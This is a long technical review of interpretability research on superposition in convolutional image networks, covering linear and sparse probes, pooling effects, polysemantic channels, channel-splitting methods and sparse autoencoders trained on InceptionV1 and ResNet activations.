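Many probes only have to decide whether a feature is present, which is easier. For the opposites, the rule "feature 1 is present if h > 0" never gives a false alarm, because only feature 1 can make h positive. It misses feature 1 only when feature 2 is active at the same position and at least as strong, which happens in 0.5% of the cases where feature 1 is active at p = 0.01. The weighted sum explains only half of the variance, but with a threshold it detects the feature almost perfectly.

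Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a probe detects a rare feature. If the feature is present with probability p = 0.01, a probe that always outputs "absent" is right 99% of the time, so it is more useful to report misses and false alarms separately.

In the four-channel code, a linear probe can detect {1,2} by checking whether h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is greater than 1. The sum is 2 when {1,2} is active alone and 0 or −2 when any other feature is. With two active features, the probe is right for 14 of the 15 possible combinations. It fails only for {1,2} with {3,4}, which produces the same channel values as {1,3} with {2,4}. Without the negative weights, the probe would use h₁ + h₂ and give false alarms, for example for {1,3} with {1,4}.

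This probe's weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), differ from the feature's direction, (1, 1, 0, 0). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the two can be almost perpendicular. A probe for one feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but it doesn't have to point along the direction of its own feature. A successful probe's weights therefore don't show which direction the network uses for the feature, unless the weight vector and the feature's direction vector both have lengths close to 1.

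Adding a ReLU to a presence detector doesn't change what it can detect at a single position, because ReLU(s + b) is positive exactly when the weighted sum s is greater than −b. The ReLU matters when a probe combines several positions.

### Pooling before or after the readout

Suppose a layer stores two features as opposites, and a researcher reads it before the ReLU, where values can be negative. Feature 1 at strength 1 gives h = 1 at one position, and feature 2 at strength 1 gives h = −1 at another. The average over the grid is zero, the same as for a blank image, so no probe on the average can detect either feature. If the researcher computes ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) at every position before averaging, each average is 1/196 and both features are recovered.

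After the ReLU, channels can no longer cancel each other, but pooling can still mix features. In the four-channel code, an image with {1,2} at one position and {3,4} at another has the same average, (1, 1, 1, 1)/196, as an image with {1,3} and {2,4} at separate positions. No probe on that average, however complex, can tell the two images apart. Each channel's maximum is also the same for both images, (1, 1, 1, 1). Applying the detector ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) at every position before pooling gives 1 where {1,2} lies and 0 everywhere else, so either kind of pooling preserves the difference between the images.

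At each of these positions only one feature is active, so there are no collisions until pooling creates them. Because averaging is linear, the average position vector is

h̄ = f̄₁w₁ + f̄₂w₂ + … + f̄_d w_d

where f̄ᵢ is the average strength of feature i over the grid. It is the same code as before, but every feature that occurs anywhere in the image is now active at once. The activation probability that matters is therefore the one per image. If it is 0.3, compared with 0.01 per position, collisions in the four-channel code become common instead of rare, and a layer with 3,000 such features has about 900 of them active in the pooled vector instead of 30. The 512 pooled numbers can't determine 900 independent strengths, even if the decoder knows which features are present.

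A flattened linear probe keeps the positions separate but still has this problem. Two images can contain opposite features at positions A and B, with feature 1 at A in one image and at B in the other. If the probe gives these positions weights a and b, the images score a − b and b − a relative to a blank image. At least one score is zero or negative, so no threshold can accept both images and reject the blank one. The four-channel code has the same problem when {1,2} and {3,4} swap places, because the two blocks add up to the same total as the blocks for {1,3} and {2,4} in both orders. A linear probe on 100,352 numbers therefore fails at a task that a shared detector with 512 weights can do if it applies a ReLU before pooling.

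A researcher can train such a detector with labels for whole images, for example by using the highest score over all positions as the image's score. However, a false alarm can then occur at any of 196 positions in each image. If the detector is wrong at 0.1% of empty positions and the errors are independent, it gives a false alarm in 18% of images without the feature. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter than for a single position.

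Pooling before probing is reasonable if the network does so itself. Many image classifiers average their last layer over the grid and apply a linear classifier to the result. That classifier can only use information that remains after averaging, so a pooled probe is a fair test for class information in the last layer. Earlier layers pass on the whole grid, so the network can use their features even if averaging would remove them.

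### The width that different decoders need

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that storing features as directions makes them "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues distinguish storage from linear access and prove that access needs many more dimensions. They require a single linear map to estimate every feature's strength to within ε, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width proportional to k² log d is enough. The proof uses random directions with so little overlap that no two features interfere by more than ε/k. Even if the interference from all k active features adds up, the error stays within ε.

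Garg and colleagues prove that any linear map needs a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) · log(d/k) when k is small compared with d, so no cleverer arrangement can do much better. The same bound applies to on/off features when the probe only has to detect whether a feature is present, and adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't lower it. The ReLU readout for opposites can still be near-perfect on average because collisions are rare, whereas the theorem is about readouts that must work in every collision.

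A network may only need to handle typical combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features and draws all directions at random. The interference then has random signs and largely cancels, so it grows with √k instead of k. A width proportional to k log d is enough for all readings to be accurate with high probability. In simulations with 512 to 4,096 features and 64 to 512 dimensions, the failure rates were close to predictions when failures were rare.

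Sparse decoders do better still because they treat the readings jointly. Basis pursuit, for example, finds the set of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that reproduce h exactly. Shi and colleagues review the classical results showing that a width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of k features exactly. This requires the feature directions to satisfy restricted isometry, meaning they roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, so two different sparse combinations never produce the same h. Random directions usually satisfy this condition at this width.

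*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a million features (d), of which 100 (k) are active. The example gives a width of about 920 for a sparse decoder and 20,000 for a linear one. The calculation sets the unknown constants in both formulas to 1, so these figures compare growth rates and are not the widths actually required. In the paper's simulations, recovery with a sparse decoder improved sharply at a width of about 2k ln(d/k).

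For 3,000 features and an error limit of ½, the three formulas give the following widths.

| Decoder | Condition | Width formula | 3 active (p = 0.001) | 30 active (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination | (4k²/ε²) ln d | 1,150 | 115,000 |
| Linear | a given combination, with 95% probability | (2k/ε²) ln(2d/0.05) | 280 | 2,800 |
| Sparse | transition seen in simulations | 2k ln(d/k) | 40 | 280 |

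The guarantee in the first row requires 115,000 channels, but 3,000 would be enough to give every feature its own, so the guarantee is useless at this size. The linear formulas give sufficient widths, though a smaller layer may still work. The table suggests that 512 channels leave ample room for a linear readout at p = 0.001 and much less at p = 0.01, while a sparse decoder might work at both.

These guarantees cover all 3,000 readings at once, which is more than a researcher with a single probe needs. With random directions of length 1, 30 active on/off features and 512 channels, the interference in one reading is typically √(30/512) = 0.24, compared with a signal of 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives false alarms at about 2% of the positions without the feature. Since the feature is present at only 1% of positions, about two out of three detections are false. With a threshold of 0.75, about 90%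 of detections are correct, but the probe misses 15% of the occurrences. In the pooled vector, with 900 active features of equal extent, the interference is typically √(900/512) = 1.33 times the signal, so a probe with its threshold at half the signal would be wrong about a third of the time.

All these calculations use random directions with positive and negative entries. The directions a network learns aren't random, and activations read after a ReLU are never negative, so the figures are only rough guides for an image network.

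Sparse decoders also need the feature directions, which are unknown for a trained network. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls compressed sensing's assumption that they are known unrealistic, and concludes that the dictionary of directions has to be learned from the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to test how much accuracy is lost by learning it. With the true directions, an iterative sparse decoder stayed at about 97% accuracy on new combinations of features, even with 10,000 features. When the decoder had to learn its dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but was less accurate than the probe with more features. The learned directions were wrong, and better decoding couldn't compensate for the errors.

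Iterative decoding has brought modest gains on real activations. On eight text-classification datasets, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B with probes on sparse codes from an iterative decoder. The probes on activations averaged 95.6% accuracy and those on sparse codes averaged 95.8%, though none of the datasets tested new combinations of concepts. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on pet photographs passed through CLIP's image encoder, which is a transformer, not a convolutional network. Refining the estimated feature strengths over 16 steps raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. A single-step readout therefore left some structure unexplained, but better reconstruction doesn't show that the extra steps recovered the network's own features.

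### What a probe's success or failure implies

A probe can fail even when the layer represents the feature. If the probe received pooled activations, the feature may have been clear at each position before pooling mixed it with other features. A probe on flattened activations may have had too few training examples. A probe shared across positions may have been trained with wrong position labels, or the feature's meaning may depend on location. A low R² can also result from the limit on linear readouts, even when a threshold would detect the feature almost perfectly.

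A researcher can test most of these explanations by first probing the activation vector at each position, using labels for each position, then measuring detection as well as R², and then trying a nonlinear readout at each position. Another useful test is to add an artificial feature to the activations, with a known direction and the same rarity and strength as the feature of interest. If the probe can't find the artificial feature, its failure to find the real one is only weak evidence that the real one is absent. If the probe easily finds the artificial feature but not the real one, the real one is more likely to be absent, although it might still have a more complicated form than a single direction.

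More flexible probes can compute a feature that the layer hasn't computed. A deep network trained on an early layer's activations could learn to recognise ears from edges, and its success would show only that the layer contained information about the edges. If it failed despite having enough data, the information needed to recognise ears would probably be missing from the layer, either because the network had discarded it or because different inputs produced the same activations.

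Packing could explain why a pooled probe fails where a position probe succeeds, but so could dilution. Weak responses to the background at 194 positions can hide the response to an ear at the other two, even if the channel responds to nothing else of interest. Comparing the two probes therefore can't show by itself that features share channels.

A successful probe shows that its input contains information about the concept in a form that this kind of probe can use. Showing that the network uses that information requires an intervention. The information may also have been readable before training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Hänni and colleagues, in which suitable networks with random weights let a linear map read every pairwise AND of their inputs. A natural control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

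The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept. In one experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used three artificial features in two dimensions and trained linear probes on examples in which features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3, were active together. The probe for feature 1 fitted these examples well but failed when feature 1 appeared with feature 3. An ear probe trained only on furry animals could fail similarly on a ceramic dog. Testing it on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because ears and fur nearly always occur together in them.

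In a layer with 512 channels, linear probes can read up to 512 features with perpendicular directions, so their success doesn't show that the layer packs in more features than it has channels. Finding more than 512 readable concepts is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how readability is measured. For uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear estimates can't add up to more than 512. If linear probes reached an R² of 0.9 for 1,000 concepts, the sum would be 900, so the concepts would have to be correlated. Good evidence for packing would be a single nonlinear or thresholded decoder that recovers well over 512 nearly uncorrelated concepts from the same position vector.

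## Channels that respond to unrelated things

Researchers noticed channels with several meanings well before there was a theory of superposition. Most of the evidence comes from trained classifiers. Researchers usually start by running many images through the network and looking at the ones that activate a given channel most. If a channel's top images show both cauliflowers and digital clocks, the layer may be packing in more features than it has channels. It may also have room for all of its features but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual channels, or training may have put the two together by accident. Cauliflowers and digital clocks might also share a visual property that people overlook.

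### Single channels and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units deserve special attention. They compared the images that most excited one unit with the images that scored highest along a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer. They tested a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, using images from outside the training data. In the digit network, one unit preferred a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and one random direction preferred a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions looked just as coherent as those for units. They concluded that the information lies in the layer's activation space as a whole rather than in individual units.

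They judged coherence by eye. A more basic problem is that coherent top images for random directions don't show that the channels are arbitrary axes. Suppose that each of 512 channels detects exactly one thing, and that each image excites one channel, always to the same level. A random direction of length 1 typically gives a channel a weight of about 0.04 in size, but the largest of the 512 weights will be around 0.13. The highest-scoring images along this direction all excite the channel with the largest weight, so they look perfectly coherent even though the channels are not arbitrary axes.

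Later studies compared channels with labelled concepts instead of relying on visual impressions. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a scene classifier with single units for objects such as trees, although its training labels named only scenes. If these layers had stored their features along randomly rotated axes, their channels would have matched concepts no better than random directions. A completely random rotation is therefore unlikely, but a partial rotation or packing is still possible.

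### A car detector that feeds dog channels

Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1 channel by channel in 2020. Unit 4e:55, a channel in a later layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out whether these have something in common, they used feature visualisation, which changes the pixels of an image step by step to raise a channel's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it excited the channel. The images for 4e:55 contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues saw no subtle property linking them.

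Olah and colleagues found their main evidence for superposition in the weights. A positive weight in a filter means that the earlier channel excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one. In a middle layer called mixed4c, they found a channel that detects cars. Car windows excite this channel in the upper part of the filter, and wheels excite it in the lower part. Some of these connections run through an intermediate layer with few channels. For these, they multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU in between.

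Olah and colleagues found that a car detector's outgoing weights spread the car feature over several channels in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. They had expected to find another car channel there. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixing can't come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues interpreted it as a way of saving channels for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

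In this circuit, the car signal reaches the dog channels through a channel that detects only cars, so a shared visual property is unlikely to explain their response to cars. A rotation could still explain it, because it would also spread one channel's feature over several channels in the next layer. Packing would require the next layer to hold more features than it has channels, but Olah and colleagues didn't count its features. They also didn't measure how well later layers recover the car feature, or how much a dog at the same position interferes with it. They didn't look for the same circuit in other networks, so cars may share channels with dogs by chance. They found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several architectures, but described even this evidence as anecdotal.

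Whatever its cause, the sharing makes the weights harder to interpret. If two connected channels each respond to five unrelated features, the weights between them represent 25 possible connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

### How common these channels are

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) estimated how many channels respond to unrelated concepts. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 types of scene. For each channel, they enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and kept only the places where activation was in the channel's top 0.5%. They compared these places with labels that people had given to every pixel, using 1,105 concepts.

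They measured agreement as the area where the channel is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. A single concept often describes a channel poorly, so they searched for logical formulas of up to ten concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". The best single label for channel 106 was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it detected sports fields in general, except football fields. Formulas raised the average agreement from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low and leaves much of the channels' behaviour unexplained.

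Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen channels by hand. They judged that 40 (31%) fired for at least some unrelated concepts and that the other 88 had a coherent meaning. For 28 of the coherent channels, the words in the formula were unrelated but the things they named looked alike. One formula was "cradle or autobus or fire escape", which all have vertical rails, a feature the dataset had no label for. Anyone who read only the formulas would have counted 68 channels (53%) as polysemantic.

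The 31% figure could still be too high, because it depends on which similarities two people could see. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts that have no natural human description, and that researchers have done little to characterise them.

The classifier was also somewhat more accurate on inputs that excited channels with well-fitting formulas (correlation 0.31). Interference in polysemantic channels could explain this pattern, but so could easy scenes that happen to excite the clearest channels. The counts don't distinguish between packing, rotated axes and accidents of training.

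### What top-activating images leave out

The estimate of 31% could also be too low, because it covers only the strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) repeated the manual inspection of 128 channels but divided each channel's whole range of activation into several bands. With the whole range included, about 85% of the channels responded to unrelated concepts, and only 15% responded to related concepts in every band.

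Some of this increase may not reflect real additional meanings. In some bands the best formula was just a list of colours, such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues call these bands unspecialised because the channel doesn't seem to detect anything specific there. Packing would produce weak responses to many unrelated things, since every feature whose direction overlaps slightly with a channel raises its activation slightly. But a channel with one meaning and some background noise could look much the same.

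The images that activate a channel most strongly may show only one of the things it responds to. Suppose a channel responds to ears with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 10, and to wheels with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 6. In a set of 50,000 images, 500 contain an ear and another 500 contain a wheel. About 200 of the ear images then score above 6, the maximum for a wheel image. A researcher who looks at the top 100 images therefore sees only ears, although the channel responds to wheels just as often.

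The images that activate a channel most strongly can hide a second meaning. They can also suggest a second meaning when the channel detects only one feature, such as vertical rails, that the images share. Feature visualisation can also mislead, because the optimised image for a channel with two meanings may show only one of them or blend the two into something hard to recognise.

Olah and colleagues studied the curve detectors in InceptionV1 using much more than the images that activated them most strongly. They examined images that caused moderate activations and drew artificial curves with different angles and curvatures. When they rotated real images, one detector gradually stopped responding as the detector for the next angle became active. They also read the incoming weights, checked that later channels used the detectors to build circles and spirals, and set weights by hand that largely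 reproduced the detectors' behaviour. They still couldn't rule out a second stimulus that was rare or caused only weak activations.

### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Before the ReLU, a channel's value is a sum of contributions from the channels in the previous layer. If cauliflowers and clocks excite a channel because of a shared shape, the same earlier channels should be responsible in both cases, but different ones should be responsible if the two objects have nothing in common. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* to find polysemantic channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and then to split them.

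They first identified the classes for which each channel matters. To estimate a channel's contribution to a class score, they multiplied its activation by the score's sensitivity to that activation and summed the products over all positions. A channel counted as relevant to a class if it made up more than 3% of the total contribution in more than 75% of the class's training images. An equal share among the layer's 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%, so only channels with an unusually large effect on a class pass this test.

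A channel that is relevant to two classes may detect something they share, such as the fur of two dog breeds. Hesse and colleagues therefore computed how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to this channel, averaged over the images of each class. They compared the resulting two vectors, one per class, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarity was below 0.5, they called the channel polysemantic for those two classes.

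Suppose the previous layer has only three channels, and their average contributions are (6, 1, 2) for clocks and (1, 6, 2) for cauliflowers. The cosine similarity is

(6·1 + 1·6 + 2·2) / (6² + 1² + 2²) = 16/41 ≈ 0.39

so the channel qualifies. To split it, the method builds three new channels from copies of its weights:

- The clock channel drops the weights from earlier channels that contribute mainly to cauliflowers.
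- The cauliflower channel drops the weights from earlier channels that contribute mainly to clocks.
- The residual channel drops both groups and keeps only the weights that belong to neither.

Adding the clock and cauliflower channels counts the shared weights twice, so the network subtracts the residual channel once. For an average clock image, the three channels have the values 8, 3 and 2, which gives the original activation of 8 + 3 − 2 = 9. The split therefore leaves the network's outputs and accuracy unchanged. Another parameter sets how much larger one contribution must be to count as "mainly" for one class. The method automatically chooses the value that separates the two new channels as strongly as possible on the training images.

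In the real network, channel 1660 was relevant to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. On images not used to make the split, one new channel responded to clocks like the original and hardly responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Feature visualisations became clearer, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the one for clocks. Hesse and colleagues then tested all channels that met their conditions. On images of its own class, a new channel's average activation was 114% or 125% of the original channel's. On images of the other class, it was −9% or −21%, and the residual channel stayed close to zero.

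This makes channels easier to interpret, but it gives little evidence of how common polysemanticity is. Hesse and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,048 channels met their conditions. They chose the three main thresholds by hand, setting the limit of 0.5 so that nearly all qualifying pairs of classes had very different meanings according to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They also selected channels whose inputs differed between two classes and then split the channels along that difference, so a clean separation was likely. For the picture of channel 1660's top patches, they chose three patches from each class out of the 16 images with the highest activations, so the split would have looked equal even with 13 clocks and three cauliflowers.

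**Splitting without class labels.** A year earlier, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had split channels without using labels. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier of several ResNets, *PURE* took the 100 images that activated it most and computed the previous layer's contributions for each image. It then clustered the images into two groups with similar contributions. Each group stands for a "virtual" neuron, and a new image belongs to the group whose average contributions are closest to its own. In ResNet-50, this separated printed letters from orcas in one channel, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in another. Unlike the method of Hesse and colleagues, *PURE* doesn't change the network, so researchers can't produce a feature visualisation for a virtual neuron.

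To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that excited the channel and measured the similarity of the crops with CLIP, a separate image model. Grouping by contributions gave more coherent groups than grouping by the activations of the channel's own layer, which also reflect everything else in the picture. To find polysemantic channels, they divided each channel's crops into two groups by CLIP similarity instead of by contributions. The algorithm always makes two groups, even for a channel with one meaning, so the evidence for multiple meanings is how much the grouping improves coherence. In ResNet-50, the improvement was larger for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 channels than for the rest.

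Contributions can also reveal a property shared by seemingly unrelated images. Channel 271 responded to toy windmills and dog ears, which CLIP placed in separate groups. But their contributions were similar, and Dreyer and colleagues concluded that the channel detects triangular shapes. Similar contributions are therefore good evidence against polysemanticity.

A channel's response to different inputs is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than its response to unrelated ones, because a network can build one concept from several cases. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which later join in channels that respond to both. Grouping the images that activate such a channel could produce two groups, even though "dog head" is a single concept.

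In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) combined grouping without labels with an exact split of the weights. Their clustering algorithm sets the number of groups automatically and can leave a channel whole. They tested it mainly on vision transformers, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. In one layer of the transformer DINOv2, the method split 673 of 768 channels. Splits based on inputs raised a coherence score, which measures how similar the top images are to one another, from 36% to 65%. Random splits of the weights did substantially worse, so the gain comes from real structure in the inputs and not just from having more units.

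### Packing, rotation or accident

Splitting channels by their inputs can make a shared visual property a less likely explanation for a channel's responses, but it can't distinguish packing from rotated axes. Hesse and colleagues name both as possible causes of the channels they split. Suppose fur raises two channels to (0.8, 0.6) and glass raises them to (0.6, 0.8). This needs no packing, because there are as many channels as features. But if fur and glass come from different earlier channels, a splitting method will divide each channel in two and produce four units for two features. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that units split from different channels may represent the same concept, so the number of units after splitting is not a count of the layer's features.

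Odd pairings such as clocks and cauliflowers don't help distinguish packing from incidental polysemanticity, because chance would produce them too. A little over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so two classes picked at random are both dogs only about 1% of the time. Most random pairs are unrelated and seldom appear together. The pairs that Hesse and colleagues found are even less informative, because the study's conditions exclude classes with similar inputs.

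There is also reason to doubt that the layers in most of these studies are short of channels. Mu and Andreas, Hesse and colleagues, and Dreyer and colleagues all examined the end of a network, where the network averages each channel over the grid and computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, at most 1,000 directions in the pooled activation can affect the output, and the layer has 2,048 channels. The ResNet-18 studied by Mu and Andreas had 512 channels for 365 classes. These layers may still hold more features than channels, such as the parts and textures used to compute the class scores, but the final classifier doesn't need to read each one separately. The middle layers of InceptionV1 are a better place to look for superposition, because they pass their whole grid on to further nonlinear layers. The evidence from those layers consists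 of a few carefully studied examples.

If polysemanticity came mainly from a shortage of channels, narrower layers should be more polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues compared two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-34 with 512 channels in its last layer and a ResNet-101 with 2,048. They split each channel's crops into two groups by CLIP similarity, which seemed to improve coherence less in the narrower network. This could mean that its channels were less polysemantic, contrary to the prediction. The comparison is weak, however, because the deeper network may represent more features. Two groups are also too few for a channel with three or more meanings, so the measure could understate polysemanticity where it is most severe. A fairer test would change only the number of channels.

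## Sparse dictionaries trained on position vectors

Methods that split channels work on one channel at a time, so they can cut a feature that spans several channels into several units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its dictionary from whole position vectors. Researchers first applied SAEs to language models and have since trained them on convolutional image networks. The dictionary entries are often easier to interpret than channels, but this doesn't show whether the layer stores its features in superposition.

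### One dictionary for all positions

Each position vector h is one training example. An SAE with D entries computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where f_i is the activation of entry i, and column i of W_d is that entry's direction d_i. Training minimises the average over many position vectors of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises total activation, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction. Without this factor, doubling every direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

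The penalty also affects weak features. If a single feature has strength s along a unit direction the SAE has already learned, the loss at activation f is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 gives an activation of 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 gives zero.

Neither formula contains the row or column of the position, so the same dictionary applies at every position in the grid. An SAE with 4,096 entries turns the 14×14×512 layer into a 14×14×4,096 block, with one map for each entry. Using one dictionary suits a convolutional layer, whose filters are also the same everywhere, and it gives 196 training examples per image.

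The method assumes that a few dictionary entries are enough to rebuild the vector at each position. An image may contain hundreds of features as long as they lie in different places. By contrast, *SALVE* (2025) describes an SAE trained on the pooled 512-number activation of a ResNet-18, so everything in the photograph has to share one sparse code. Even at single positions, the right amount of sparsity is uncertain. According to *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, effective SAEs for vision can be substantially less sparse than those for language, so settings that work for text may not work for images.

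Training on separate position vectors also discards the arrangement of the grid. The SAE can't learn that an eye lies to the left of a snout unless the layer has already combined the two within one position vector. A dog that fills 40% of the grid supplies 78 training examples and an ear supplies two, so minimising reconstruction error favours features that cover many positions. If a direction means one thing in the top right corner and another elsewhere, the SAE represents both meanings with the same dictionary entry, unless other channels reveal the location.

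*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always appear together. If every ear in the training images came with fur at the same position, one dictionary entry for "furry ear" would reconstruct the activations as well as two separate entries, and at a lower penalty.

### Gorton's missing curve detectors

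The first detailed results came from InceptionV1, the classifier where Olah and colleagues had studied curve detectors by hand. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on its five early layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. The dictionaries had twice as many entries as channels in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b, where she used only one group of channels per layer.

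She sampled ten positions from each training image and trained each SAE on 5 billion activations. This took about 500 passes through the data, which implies roughly 10 million different position vectors.

Most positions in InceptionV1 produce small activations, for example on plain backgrounds. To avoid spending most of the computation on them, Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the length of their activation vectors. This changes how common a feature appears to be, so the activation frequencies of a dictionary trained this way aren't estimates of the per-position probability p. Suppose 180 positions have vectors of length 1 and the other 16 have vectors of length 10. Those 16 positions make up 8% of the grid but 47% of draws, so a feature that occurs only there looks almost six times as common as it is.

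To interpret each entry, she divided its range of activation into ten equal intervals and looked at random examples from each, not just the top images, alongside feature visualisations. One entry in conv2d1 detected brightness gradients. The channel that contributed most to it was number 44, which earlier attempts had failed to classify. The SAE divided this channel among entries for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and more complex line patterns. In mixed3b, a channel that preferred boundaries with fur on one side contributed to a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur.

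Earlier researchers had found channels in mixed3b that detect curves at different angles, but some angles had no matching channel. Gorton tested her dictionary entries with artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some entries closely matched the known channels, and others responded to curves at angles that those channels missed.

The new entries show that the layer carries information about curves at those angles, but they can appear without packing. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular channels for curves at 0° and 45°, and a curve halfway between them excites both to 0.71. An SAE with one entry per channel needs a total activation of 1.41 to rebuild this vector. With an extra entry pointing along (0.71, 0.71), it needs only 1. The third entry therefore lowers the penalty, although the two channels already hold all the information. A larger dictionary could divide the angles more finely.

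Later that year, in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold, meaning a continuous curved surface. If so, the number of curve entries would depend partly on how finely the dictionary divides that surface.

The main experiment in that paper used a different kind of dictionary, which took a position vector from an ordinary image as input and predicted the vectors at the corresponding point in 32 versions of the image, made by rotating it to 16 angles and mirroring each result. Two entries counted as versions of each other if their predictions matched after a rotation. As with the shapes themselves, a curve entry matched itself only after a full turn, while a line entry also did so after half a turn. The entries formed clearer families than those of an ordinary SAE, with curves and other shapes in separate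 clusters.

Channel 359 in mixed3b (mixed3b/n/359) responds to curves at two very different angles, and researchers already suspected it was polysemantic. Gorton's SAE divided it mainly among three entries: two that each responded to one of the curves, and one that still responded to both. She suspected the double-curve entry was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve entry fell and those of the single-curve entries grew.

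This supports her suspicion. If the two curves often occurred together, a higher penalty should have favoured the double entry, because one active entry adds less to the penalty than two. But the result doesn't distinguish packing from a rotation, since an SAE could also separate two perpendicular features that share a channel. Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered its examples as illustrations of a trend she hadn't yet tested systematically.

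### Features spread across branches

After its first three convolutional layers, InceptionV1 has layers that run filters of different sizes in parallel and join their outputs into one position vector. Each of these outputs is a group of channels called a branch. Gorton at first assumed that a feature would stay in the branch whose filter size suited it best, so to save computation she trained the mixed3a dictionary on the 3×3 branch alone and the mixed3b dictionary on the 5×5 branch alone.

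She corrected this assumption in a later version of the paper, after training an SAE on all of mixed3b. For each entry, she measured how much of its direction lay in the 5×5 branch, counting only positive weights. The share reached about 80% for the most concentrated entries, many of which were curve detectors, and was close to zero for others. No entry lay entirely in the branch, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. She concluded that the features she had reported were still valid, but that single-branch dictionaries miss other features.

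The correction also affects what an SAE on a single branch can show about packing. Two features may have the same weights in the 5×5 branch but different weights elsewhere, in which case the branch SAE merges them even though the next layer can easily separate them. Finding more features than channels in one branch would also not show superposition in the layer, because the other branches add dimensions.

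Gorton's early experiments on later layers gave mixed results. In mixed4e the entries were distributed among the branches much as in mixed3b, but in mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, only a small fraction were strongly concentrated in the 5×5 branch. She explored mixed5b separately in 2024. According to Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), that work found interpretable features behind polysemantic channels and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. These results extend the method to high-level features, but mixed5b, like other final layers, is a poor place to test for a shortage of channels because it has 1,024 of them for about 1,000 classes.

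Bozoukov trained SAEs on the middle layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e, using all branches together, as Gorton's correction recommends. These were k-sparse autoencoders, which keep the k largest entries at each position and set the rest to zero, rather than penalizing activation. Here k was 32. Each dictionary had 16 times as many entries as its layer had channels and was trained on about a billion vectors from the ten strongest positions in every image.

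Because k is fixed at 32, the SAE can't measure sparsity. A layer with 512 channels gets 8,192 dictionary entries, so the average entry is active for 32/8,192, or 0.4%, of the vectors, whatever the images contain. Even a position on a plain wall would get 32 active entries, although the training data included few such positions.

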